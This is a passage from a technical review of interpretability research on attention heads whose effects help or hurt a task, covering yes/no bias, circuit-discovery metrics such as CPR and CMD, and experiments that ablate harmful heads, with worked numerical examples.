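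This still measures where heads read, and a head that attends to "No" could be lowering that token's logit. Yu and colleagues retrained the query and key weights of high-scoring heads, one head at a time, instead of ablating them. They used questions where the model knew the answer but had wrongly said "no".

The results for LLaMA3-8B on school mathematics problems show why a bias needs its own measure. Retraining raised the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" from 34% to 84%, but its overall accuracy rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%. The published figures imply that about half of the questions had "yes" as the correct answer, so accuracy on "no" questions must have fallen from roughly 74% to 25%. The retraining seems to have replaced a bias towards "no" with one towards "yes". Yu and colleagues point to the F1 score, which rose from 0.43 to 0.65, but a model that answered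 "yes" to every question would get about 0.67 on a balanced test. The result was more convincing on multi-step factual questions, where accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.7%.

A follow-up by three of the same researchers, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025), suggests that the bias is mostly towards the word "No". It compares models' answers to the same questions in two formats, yes/no and a choice between two statements. The models leaned further towards the negative answer when they had to answer "No". This difference was clearest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, where it appeared in 24 of 28 model-dataset pairs.

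They also measured the attention score again, and it didn't always change in the same direction as the bias. Asking the models to reason step by step usually made the bias worse but slightly lowered the score. Attention to "No" apparently explains only part of the bias.

Not all models lean towards "no", either. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate "no" bias in every model it tested on yes/no datasets, but *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) examines a bias towards "yes" in models that take images, and the models in the logical inference benchmark leaned in different directions. It is therefore better to measure the push, including its sign, than to assume its direction.

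Even a head that consistently pushes towards "no" could be pushing towards a verdict, a particular word or the position of an option in the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied these three separately across ten leading models and found that the largest apparent biases were almost entirely about surface form. A researcher studying a head could do the same, for instance by letting "A" stand for "no" in half of the prompts.

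In other work on fixed preferences, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024, *UniBias*) look for heads that ignore the question. They count a head as biased only if it favours some labels over others and this preference varies very little between inputs. In Llama-2 7B, they found that head 16.29 attends mostly to the last example in the prompt, whatever the right answer is. Head 16.19 usually attends more to the example whose label matches the right answer, and this pattern alone would classify 35 of 40 test sentences correctly. The low-variance requirement separates these two kinds of head, much as the "no" minus "yes" score does in the table.

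The sign also matters for social bias. *Bias A-head?* (2023) gives each head a signed bias score and finds that masking the three most negative heads makes the model more biased. This is consistent with those heads counteracting bias, but masking random heads also increased bias, which weakens the evidence.

### Finding out when a head helps

Once a researcher knows that a head has mixed effects, the next step is to find out what separates the inputs where it helps from those where it hurts. A general method is to choose a property of the inputs before looking at the effects, group the inputs by that property, and average the effects within each group. Splitting by the correct answer, as with a and b, is one example.

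For head 10.7, a natural property is whether the correct next token already appears in the text. The head lowers tokens that the model is about to repeat, so it should hurt when a repeat is correct and help otherwise. In an invented example, a repeat is correct on 40% of predictions, where the average effect is −0.02, and the average on the other 60% is +0.03. The signed mean is

0.4 × (−0.02) + 0.6 × 0.03 = +0.010

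The group averages explain the small net benefit far better than the signed mean does. To see how much of the mixture a grouping explains, drop the sign of each group's average and weight it by the group's share of the inputs:

grouped size = sum over groups of (share of inputs) · |signed mean of the group|

The grouped size always lies between the size of the mean and the absolute mean. For head B, a property that perfectly predicts when the head helps gives averages of +2 and −2, so the grouped size is 2, equal to the absolute mean. If the property is irrelevant, both averages are close to zero, and so is the grouped size.

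It is circular to group inputs by whether the head's effect on them is positive or negative, then describe the head as having two modes. The grouped size is then the help total plus the harm total, which equals the absolute mean for every head. Even head D, which does nothing, would seem to have one mode that adds 0.48 and another that subtracts 0.48. Reading through the inputs with negative effects is still a good way to form a hypothesis, as long as the researcher then tests it on new inputs.

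Grouping inputs by whether the intact model answered correctly is a less obvious version of this mistake. The head is part of the intact model, so inputs where it helped are more likely to be in the "correct" group.

Negation is a convenient property to group by, because adding "not" to a prompt changes the right answer and little else. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" with their negated versions. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of the plain prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. When they stopped attention in the later layers from carrying information between positions, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 67.8%. Late attention seems to promote answers such as "frog" with or without the "not", which would help on the plain prompts and hurt on the negated ones.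 However, the experiment disabled whole layers of heads rather than individual ones. The 67.8% also probably overstates the gain, because it is for the starting layer that gave the best result.

Some heads do adjust to negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes head 31.13 in Gemma 3 12B, which supports "Madrid" less when the question asks what is not the capital of Spain than when it asks what is. But this analysis covers only prompts where the model gave a suitable alternative. The models tested repeated the original answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases, and the head may well adjust less in those cases.

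### Keeping the sign to find retrieval heads

A researcher can also divide up a head's work by the part of the text it reads from. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, did this to find heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. Their tests hide one relevant sentence, the "needle", among thousands of unrelated tokens, and word the question so that the model can't simply copy the answer from the needle. For each token that a head reads, they compute how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the correct answer. The score is then

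(sum over the needle) − (needle length / length of the rest) · (sum over the rest)

averaged over the steps where the model produces the answer. The second term is what a stretch of ordinary text as long as the needle would contribute.

Earlier attention-based methods set negative scores to zero. Gema and colleagues keep them because they take a negative score to mean that the head's support for the answer comes mainly from outside the needle, perhaps from general associations. The sign here therefore shows where a head gets its information, not whether it helps or hurts.

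Keeping the sign made a useful control possible. On Qwen3-8B, mean-ablating the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered answer quality from 0.401 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answer quality was 0.292 with the 50 heads picked by the best earlier method, and between 0.358 and 0.402 with random heads. One possible objection is that removing heads chosen for writing the answer is bound to lower the answer's score. Ablating the 50 heads with the most negative scores served as a control, and performance stayed close to normal. A ranking by absolute value would have mixed the highest-scoring heads with the most negative ones.

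The control is less decisive than Gema and colleagues suggest, because a negative score can arise in two ways. A head scores −1.8 if it adds 0.2 to the answer's logit from the needle and 2.0 from an equal length of other text. A head also scores −1.8 if it reads only the needle and lowers the logit by 1.8, as a copy-suppressing head might. If the bottom 50 include both kinds, removing them together could leave performance unchanged because their effects cancel. Reporting the contributions from the needle and the other text separately would show which kind each head is.

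The scores also measure only direct effects. When Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same. They therefore claim that the high-scoring heads matter as a group, but not that each one matters individually.

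## Should a circuit include heads that work against the answer?

Researchers who want to explain how a model performs a whole task usually look for a circuit, a subset of its components and connections that can do the task without the rest. They then have to decide whether to include components like head 10.7, which lowers the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues included both of their negative name movers in the circuit for the name task, even though the circuit scores higher without them. Someone looking for the smallest part of GPT-2 small that gets the answer right would have left them out.

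### Scoring edges, then selecting them

Automated circuit discovery first scores every component, then uses the scores to choose which components to keep. Many recent methods score edges instead of heads, so a circuit can keep some of a head's connections and drop others. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes an attribution score for each edge, with the source's output on a corrupted prompt as the replacement. For an edge from component u to component v,

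score = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the loss with respect to v's input)

The loss here is minus the task score, so a positive value means that the edge helps. Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over five blends of the corrupted and clean prompts to avoid missing edges whose gradient is near zero at the clean prompt. This method is called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

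The simplest way to select a circuit of n edges is to take the n highest-ranked ones, but some of those may not connect to anything else in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues instead start at the model's output and repeatedly add the highest-ranked edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. This greedy search gave them more faithful circuits.

Both procedures usually rank edges by the absolute value of their mean score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes how researchers average each edge's scores over the samples, then keep the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* defines an absolute score for a pair of prompts and averages over many pairs, but it doesn't make clear whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging.

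If a researcher averages each edge's effects before ranking the edges, an edge whose helpful and harmful effects cancel ranks low by either signed or absolute score. The choice between the two rankings only matters for edges that mostly help or mostly hurt.

Hanna and colleagues explain in a footnote why they don't take the edges with the highest signed scores. Doing so would give a circuit that performs better, but it would discard components that matter because they lower performance.

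### Two goals and two metrics

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the parts of a model that improve its performance on a task, and the other is to find every part with a measurable effect, whether it helps or hurts. Many studies mix the two, for instance by selecting components for the second goal and then evaluating the circuit on the first. The MIB benchmark has a separate metric for each goal.

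Both metrics start from the same formula:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (full model's score − fully ablated model's score)

The score is the logit difference, and everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that faithfulness can lie outside that range, so reading it as a percentage can be misleading. It is above 1 if the circuit scores higher than the full model, and negative if the circuit scores lower than the fully ablated one.

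Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, with k, the share of edges in the circuit, running from 0.1% to 100%. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from 0 to 1

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Circuits for CPR add the edges with the highest signed scores first, so edges that hurt come last. For CMD, the ranking uses absolute scores, so an edge with a score of −3 comes before one with +2.

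The ten sizes are unevenly spaced, and circuits with at least a fifth of the model's edges cover 80% of the range of k, so large circuits mostly determine both metrics. Random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. A random half of the edges is nearly useless, so the curve stays close to 0 up to k = 50% and then climbs to 1 for the full model, forming a triangle with an area of 0.25.

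Some published CPR values are far above 1. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.5 for GPT-2 small on the name task and up to 5.6 for Gemma-2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. A value of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the right name 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does. This can happen because signed ranking adds the opposing edges last, so most of the circuits contain the edges that raise "Mary" but lack the ones that lower it. A high CPR is therefore a sign that the method has separated helpful edges from harmful ones, but the circuits don't behave much like the model.

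CPR values from different papers may not be comparable either. Mueller and colleagues report a highest value of 3.20 for the same model and task. They mostly took the top-ranked edges, while Nikankin and colleagues used greedy search, which may explain some of the difference.

### Two small examples

Suppose a model has three edges that contribute +4, +1 and −2 to the score, and that these contributions add up. The full model scores 3, and with no edges it scores 0. For CPR and CMD, this example uses averages over the circuit sizes instead of areas to keep the arithmetic short.

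| Ranking | Order of edges | Faithfulness at sizes 1, 2, 3 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | +4, +1, −2 | 1.33, 1.67, 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Absolute | +4, −2, +1 | 1.33, 0.67, 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Signed ranking gives the better CPR and absolute ranking the better CMD, as Mueller and colleagues intended. Absolute ranking adds the −2 edge second, which corrects the circuit's overshoot.

In a second model, the contributions are −3, +2, +2 and +2. The full model again scores 3.

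| Ranking | Order of edges | Faithfulness at sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | +2, +2, +2, −3 | 0.67, 1.33, 2, 1 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Absolute | −3, +2, +2, +2 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Absolute ranking now gives the worse result on both metrics, including the one it is meant for. The largest edge is harmful, so the first circuit only pushes away from the answer, and the next two don't have enough helpful edges to make up for it.

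Something similar seems to happen in real models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one, ranking edges by absolute score. Several circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges have negative faithfulness. With 128 edges, for example, faithfulness is 0.13 in the standard model and −0.09 in the adversarially trained one. The paper says absolute ranking probably let in edges with negative effects, but it leaves signed ranking to future work, so this explanation is untested.

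### Does CMD punish methods for being right?

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object to CMD because a method gets a worse CMD for correctly finding a strong negative component. The method gives the component a high absolute score, so the component enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

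The second example supports them. A method that estimates all four contributions perfectly gets a CMD of 1.00. A method that wrongly scores the harmful edge as 0 would rank it last and get a CMD of 0.42, which is better despite the error.

But in the first example, missing the −2 edge would worsen the CMD from 0.22 to 0.33, because the circuit would overshoot for longer. Finding a negative edge makes the CMD worse only if the edge enters the circuit before there are enough helpful edges for it to offset.

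The problem in the second example comes more from the ranking than from the metric. Adding the edges in the order +2, +2, −3, +2 gives faithfulness values of 0.67, 1.33, 0.33 and 1, and a CMD of 0.33. This CMD is lower than either standard ranking gives, and the order includes the harmful edge before the end. Distance from the full model is a reasonable metric if the goal is to explain everything the model does, but sorting edges by absolute score does not reliably make that distance small.

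On the real benchmark, the penalty for one early mistake is also limited. If all the circuits with up to 1% of the edges had a faithfulness of −1, their distance from 1 would be 2, which would add about 0.02 to the CMD. That is small compared with a random circuit's CMD of 0.75, but not negligible, because the best methods on the name task have CMDs between 0.01 and 0.04.

Edin and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since their own method, GIM, does much better on CPR than on CMD. GIM addresses a kind of self-repair inside attention. If a head attends to two positions that hold the same information, lowering one attention score shifts attention to the other position and the output barely changes. The gradient is then close to zero for both scores, although the output depends on the two positions together. GIM computes gradients as if attention were spread more evenly, which approximates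 changing several scores at once. It also corrects for two other interactions, one in the model's normalization and one in products of two activations.

Averaged over the benchmark's 11 model-task pairs, GIM has a CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG. On CMD the two perform about equally well. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive edges from negative ones, which would raise CPR but not affect a ranking by absolute score. This is plausible, but they don't check the signs against exact ablations. The two metrics could also give different results because CPR has no upper limit, whereas EAP-IG's CMD is already within 0.04 of a perfect score on many of the tasks.

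*Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) takes the absolute value at a different step. It modifies CPR to capture a circuit's total effect regardless of direction:

Abs-CPR = |circuit's response − corrupted response| / |full model's response − corrupted response|

Abs-CPR is the absolute value of faithfulness, so a circuit that pushes the answer the wrong way can match the full model's score of 1, as the circuit with only the −3 edge does in the second example. Effects inside a circuit still cancel before the absolute value is taken, so the −3 edge together with one +2 edge scores only 0.33. The paper reports that Abs-CPR tends to rise with circuit size and then level off or decline, and attributes this to less relevant connections. Added edges that oppose the earlier ones could produce the same decline.

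### Choosing edges by their sign

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and tried to improve the selection stage. They first checked how stable the signs were by scoring the edges on ten samples of the data. In GPT-2 small on the name task, 9.1% of edges were positive in some samples and negative in others, compared with 6.5% in the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. These percentages exclude edges whose average score was practically zero.

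They then tested three changes, separately and in combination:

- Reserve a share of the circuit's places for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the remaining places by absolute score.
- Remove edges whose sign isn't consistent when the data are resampled.
- Replace the greedy search with integer linear programming, which looks for the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

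Reserving places should help in cases like the second example. If half the places are reserved, rounding up, the first place goes to a +2 edge instead of the −3 edge, and the CMD falls from 1.00 to 0.58.

The table shows results for the first two changes on the benchmark's validation data, with each used alone with the greedy search. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy only | CMD, places reserved | CMD, unstable edges removed | CPR, greedy only | CPR, unstable edges removed |
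|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.0411 | 0.0221 | 0.0965 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.0254 | 0.0217 | 0.2849 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-2, names | 0.0564 | 0.0606 | 0.0350 | 5.44 | 5.61 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1403 | 0.1484 | 0.3260 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.1234 | 0.1058 | 0.0906 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.0417 | 0.0548 | 0.0489 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

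Reserving places nearly halved the CMD for GPT-2 small, but it helped in only three of the six settings. The improvement may also be partly luck, because Nikankin and colleagues chose each setting's reserved share from nine candidates using the same validation data.

There is no good evidence yet that reserving places helps on new data. The test results for CMD cover only the combination of reserved places with linear programming, which beat the greedy search in four of the six settings, by small margins (0.0294 against 0.0308 for GPT-2 small). But in those four settings, the combination's validation CMD was identical to that of linear programming alone, so reserving places apparently changed nothing. Reserving places did make a difference in the other two settings, but there the combination did worse than the greedy search on the test data.

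In early experiments, linear programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are inaccurate. Even accurate scores might not be enough because, as Mueller and colleagues note, the effect of ablating each edge alone may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

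### What are the unstable edges doing?

Removing unstable edges raised CPR by 1% to 16% in all six settings, but made CMD worse in four. For Qwen-2.5 on the name task, CMD became 11 times as large.

If the unstable edges were just noise, removing them should have left the circuits about as close to the full model as before. An edge changes sign between samples when its average effect is small compared with the sampling error. Such an edge may do almost nothing, or it may have large effects that nearly cancel, like those of the invented head B. Removing an edge of the second kind would change how the model behaves.

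Two other explanations are possible. Many edges with tiny individual effects could matter together. The filter might also leave too few edges to fill the largest circuits, which carry the most weight in the CMD. To investigate, one could average the absolute effects of each removed edge and correct for measurement error. This average would be large for edges with mixed effects and close to zero for idle ones.

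The filter itself is looser than it appears. Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the original one with replacement. For each edge, they

1. draw ten datasets, each as large as the original, and compute the edge's score on each one;
2. take the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten scores;
3. compute the interval μ ± 1.96 · σ/√10, and keep the edge if the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold.

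Dividing by √10 is a mistake if the interval is meant to show how much the score depends on the choice of examples. Each of the ten scores is an average over a full-sized dataset, so σ already estimates that uncertainty, and the usual 95% interval would be μ ± 1.96σ. The narrower interval shows only how precisely ten resamples estimate the average over all possible resamples of the same data. Running more resamples would shrink it towards zero width without any new data.

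The published interval is therefore too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If the threshold is zero, an edge passes when its average is more than 0.62σ from zero, when it should need 1.96σ. An edge that only just passes would have the opposite sign in about 27% of resamples. An edge with no real average effect would pass more than half of the time instead of roughly one time in twenty. (A threshold further from zero would catch more of these.)

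The filter also gets looser as the number of resamples grows. Nikankin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15 resamples. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, CPR fell from 1.39 to 1.25 to 1.08, but for GPT-2 small it rose slightly, from 3.16 to 3.20. With the correct interval, the filter would remove more edges. It is hard to predict from these numbers whether that would raise CPR further, and removing more edges could well make CMD even worse.

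### The shared task

Nikankin and colleagues developed these methods for a public competition based on the MIB benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The organizers, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), conclude in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that there was no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

An entry combining all three of Nikankin and colleagues' changes had especially good CMDs, including 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the name task. Another team's method, which averages the scores of four existing methods, had the best CPRs, including 2.43 for GPT-2 small.

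Arad and colleagues suggest that removing edges with inconsistent effects and mixing positive with high-magnitude edges may together have made the circuits behave more like the whole model. This fits poorly with the validation results above, where removing these edges alone usually made circuits less like the model. The combined entry also had a CMD of 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. That task has only 110 training examples, so the signs of many edges are probably hard to estimate.

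The comparison with older methods also needs care. Arad and colleagues say their results are for a private test set, but the CPRs they list for EAP-IG match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. Mueller and colleagues also give private-set values. The combined entry's CPRs on the name task are no higher than those values for three of the four models: 1.89 against 1.89 for GPT-2 small, 1.71 against 1.73 for Qwen-2.5 and 3.01 against 3.03 for Gemma-2.

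### One circuit for many inputs

Both rankings assume that an edge's average score describes it reasonably well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) question this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which treats circuit discovery as estimating the mean of many per-input effects from a limited sample. To separate real variation from approximation error, they computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual name prompts. These effects varied widely across prompts from the same distribution. Gradient approximations added more noise, and small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

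Wu and colleagues found that a better score, from their method CEAP, makes circuits somewhat more stable. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a component's output by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. CEAP multiplies the change in each step of the path by the gradient at that step, then adds up the products.

CEAP and EAP-IG can even give effects with opposite signs. Suppose a component's output rises by 3 in the first half of the path, where each unit lowers the score by 1, and by another 1 in the second half, where each unit raises the score by 2. The true effect is −3 + 2 = −1, and CEAP gives this value. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets +2. When Wu and colleagues ran both methods on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits CEAP found in different samples overlapped with each other at least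 as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

A circuit that looks faithful on average can look very unfaithful on single inputs. For one sentence in a test of subject-verb agreement, faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1 with a circuit of 31 edges, but about 80 away from it with a larger circuit. These extreme values arose mainly because faithfulness divides by the full model's change in score between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and that change is close to zero on some inputs. The inputs with the worst faithfulness tended to be those where the model's behaviour was weakest, and the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those inputs.

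Opposing edges could produce such a case. If two edges contribute +5 and −4.9, the full model's change is only 0.1, and a circuit with just the first edge has a faithfulness of 50. Wu and colleagues propose instead that, on inputs where the model responds weakly, the important edges contribute much less than usual while the minor ones contribute about the same. The edges left out of the circuit would then make up a larger part of the total.

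The order of averaging and dividing therefore matters. Suppose the full model's changes on two inputs are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 1.1. Dividing the circuit's change by the model's on each input and then averaging gives a faithfulness of 5.95, almost entirely because of the second input. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 1.15. Wu and colleagues argue that a score for a whole dataset should be more lenient towards inputs where the model's change is small, and dividing the totals does this.

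But dividing totals lets errors cancel between inputs. If the model's changes are 4 and 4 and the circuit's are 6 and 2, the circuit is wrong by half on both inputs but still has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its CMD contribution is also zero, because CMD takes the absolute value after averaging. To catch these errors, a researcher can divide the average size of the gap between the circuit's change and the model's by the average size of the model's change. The result is 0.5 here and 0.34 in the previous example, where 0 is the best possible value.

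Changing the wording of a prompt has a larger effect than resampling. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Averaging scores over both groups lowers the score of an edge that matters in only one, and can remove from the circuit an edge that helps in one and hurts in the other. In one test, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one sentence made the model favour singular verbs on another. Averaging scores within each template and comparing their signs before pooling them would reveal such reversals between templates.

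## Does removing heads that hurt improve a model?

Leaving a harmful head out of a circuit changes only the description of a model. A researcher can also delete the head from the model itself and test whether the model gets better at its task. Several groups have tried this, and the target score usually went up. Such a gain is more credible if they chose the heads on some data and measured the gain on other data, and if deleting the same number of random heads improves the score less.

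### Pruning a multilingual model

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for harmful heads in XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They trained it further on English examples only, then tested it in 15 languages on XNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Multilingual models get worse at each language as they cover more languages. Held and Yang suspected that some heads respond to a pattern in one language and add noise in the others.

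Michel et al.'s importance score can't pick out such heads, because it ranks harmful heads as high as helpful ones. Held and Yang used the Shapley value instead, which comes from game theory and divides a team's winnings among its players. Imagine a model with no heads that gets them back one at a time, in random order. A head's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins:

Shapley value of h = average over orders of [ V(heads already in, plus h) − V(heads already in) ]

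where V is the score with those heads minus the score with none. Suppose that a model has two heads, and that V is 4 with only head A, 1 with only head B, and 3 with both.

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +4 | −1 |
| B, then A | +2 | +1 |
| Shapley value | +3 | 0 |

Shapley values always add up to V for the full model, which is 3 here. The ordinary head effects, +2 for A and −1 for B, add up to only 1.

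The example also shows a drawback of the Shapley value. Head B has a Shapley value of zero, yet removing it from the full model raises the score from 3 to 4. The Shapley value gives equal weight to the case where A is already gone, which doesn't matter to someone who only plans to remove B. Held and Yang partly avoid this problem by ignoring combinations with fewer than half of the heads.

That shortcut also saves computation. An exact calculation for XLM-R's 144 heads would require testing 2^144 combinations, so the method sampled random orders and stopped sampling a head once it was very unlikely to be harmful. This still took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient score and several days on one graphics processor.

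For each language, they computed the values on 512 development examples, removed the heads whose values were reliably negative, and measured accuracy on a separate test set. They did the same for a second task, labelling words by part of speech. For comparison, they also removed the same number of heads at random and, separately, in order of Michel et al.'s score.

| Heads removed | XNLI, average change over 15 languages | Chinese part-of-speech accuracy |
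|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% |
| Random | −3.5 points | 55.3% |
| Lowest gradient importance | +0.4 points | 48.9% |
| Negative Shapley value | +1.6 points | 62.6% |

On XNLI, removing between four and nine heads raised the score in every language, from 0.4 points in Swahili to 3.8 in Chinese. Removing heads chosen from English data alone also raised the score by an average of 1.6 points across the 15 languages, so the choice of heads didn't just reflect chance in one language's sample.

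The headline gain of 24.7% is the relative improvement in Chinese part-of-speech accuracy, which rose from 50.2% to 62.6%. This is by far the largest result but also the least convincing, because removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy by 5.1 points, about 40% of the full gain. The intact model seems to do so badly on this test that almost any disturbance helps. In seven of the 13 languages, no head had a reliably negative value for this task, so Held and Yang removed none.

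The fifth head of layer six fits their explanation well because its value is positive for Swahili and strongly negative for the other 14 languages. But removing the heads chosen from English, which probably include this one, lowered Swahili accuracy only from 63.4% to 63.3%, so this head must help Swahili very little on this task.

### Heads that copy wrong answers

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied prompts whose worked examples have wrong labels. A prompt might label onions and garlic as "sport", then ask for the label of beet. Models tend to follow the mistaken pattern. Across 14 text classification datasets, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones.

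They suspected that the harmful heads attend from the new item to the labels of similar earlier items and copy those labels. They scored each head by its attention to the labels of examples in the same class as the new item, minus its average attention to the other labels, and took the five highest-scoring heads on a toy dataset. On that dataset, these "false induction heads" raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, while the difference for random heads was about zero. They zero-ablated the five heads on the 14 real datasets.

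Removing the five heads shrank the gap between accuracy after correct examples and accuracy after wrong ones by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads barely reduced it. Accuracy after correct examples fell by only 1.26 points on average, against an original gap of about 28 points, so little of the narrowing came from that drop. The drop varied by dataset, however, and was 9.2 points on one of them.

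A strength of this experiment is that Halawi and colleagues selected heads by their attention patterns on a different task, so chance gains on the test sets could not have influenced the selection. However, they removed individual heads only in GPT-J. When they zeroed all the attention heads in the later layers, accuracy after wrong examples rose by ten points in GPT-J but fell slightly in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. Removing heads may therefore not help every model.

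It is also debatable whether copying the examples is a fault. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the prompt is one too high and the model should continue the pattern. It finds that models handle this task and false labels similarly, by working out an ordinary answer, then changing it to fit the examples. A model may therefore need a head that repeats a user's mistakes when the user wants it to follow an unusual rule.

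### Biased heads in an image model

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often calls a land bird a waterbird if there is water in the background. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible, using only validation images in which the bird and the background don't match. For each head, they compared how often it made the largest direct contribution when CLIP was wrong and when CLIP was right. They selected the heads that stood out in the wrong cases for removal by mean ablation. They also strengthened the heads that stood out in the right cases by adding features that distinguish the two kinds of bird.

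The table gives accuracy on separate test images for the group of birds and backgrounds on which each model does worst.

| Change to the model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Biased heads removed | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Useful heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

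Removal alone raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points in the worst group and by about 3 points on average, so the other groups didn't lose accuracy overall. But strengthening the useful heads helped more in all three models. The random control includes both steps, so it doesn't show what removing random heads alone would do.

Yeo and colleagues also tried choosing the heads from all the validation images, including those where bird and background match. A head that responds to the background pushes towards the right answer on matching images and the wrong one on the rest, so mixing the two makes it easy to mistake for a head that recognises birds. In ViT-B/16, the smallest model, the procedure therefore strengthened the wrong heads, and accuracy in the worst group was 15% instead of 73.3%. The change hardly affected the larger models.

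### Newer cases

Several recent experiments remove heads from models that answer questions about images. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) sorts heads into those that drive hallucination and those that resist it, then tests them on 500 held-out cases in five models. Removing the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate, removing the resisting heads raised it, and removing both gave a rate in between. Removing the same number of random heads made little difference. This is better evidence than a lower rate alone, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to move the rate in both directions.

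In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompt misstates how many objects are in a picture. The researchers ranked heads by how often removing one switched the answer to the true count. They removed the top one, three, five or ten heads together, choosing the number separately for each model.

*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) suppresses the 15% of heads that attend least to the image in each layer of LLaVA, another image model. Hallucination fell significantly, but the answers became shorter and their F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing items, also fell. The model may have hallucinated less partly because shorter answers mention fewer things that could be wrong.

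Removing too many heads also hurts a model. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values raised accuracy, but performance collapsed after 100 to 400 heads, depending on the model and the task. Removing more heads after that turned right answers into wrong ones and produced no new right answers.

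### How much of a gain is luck?

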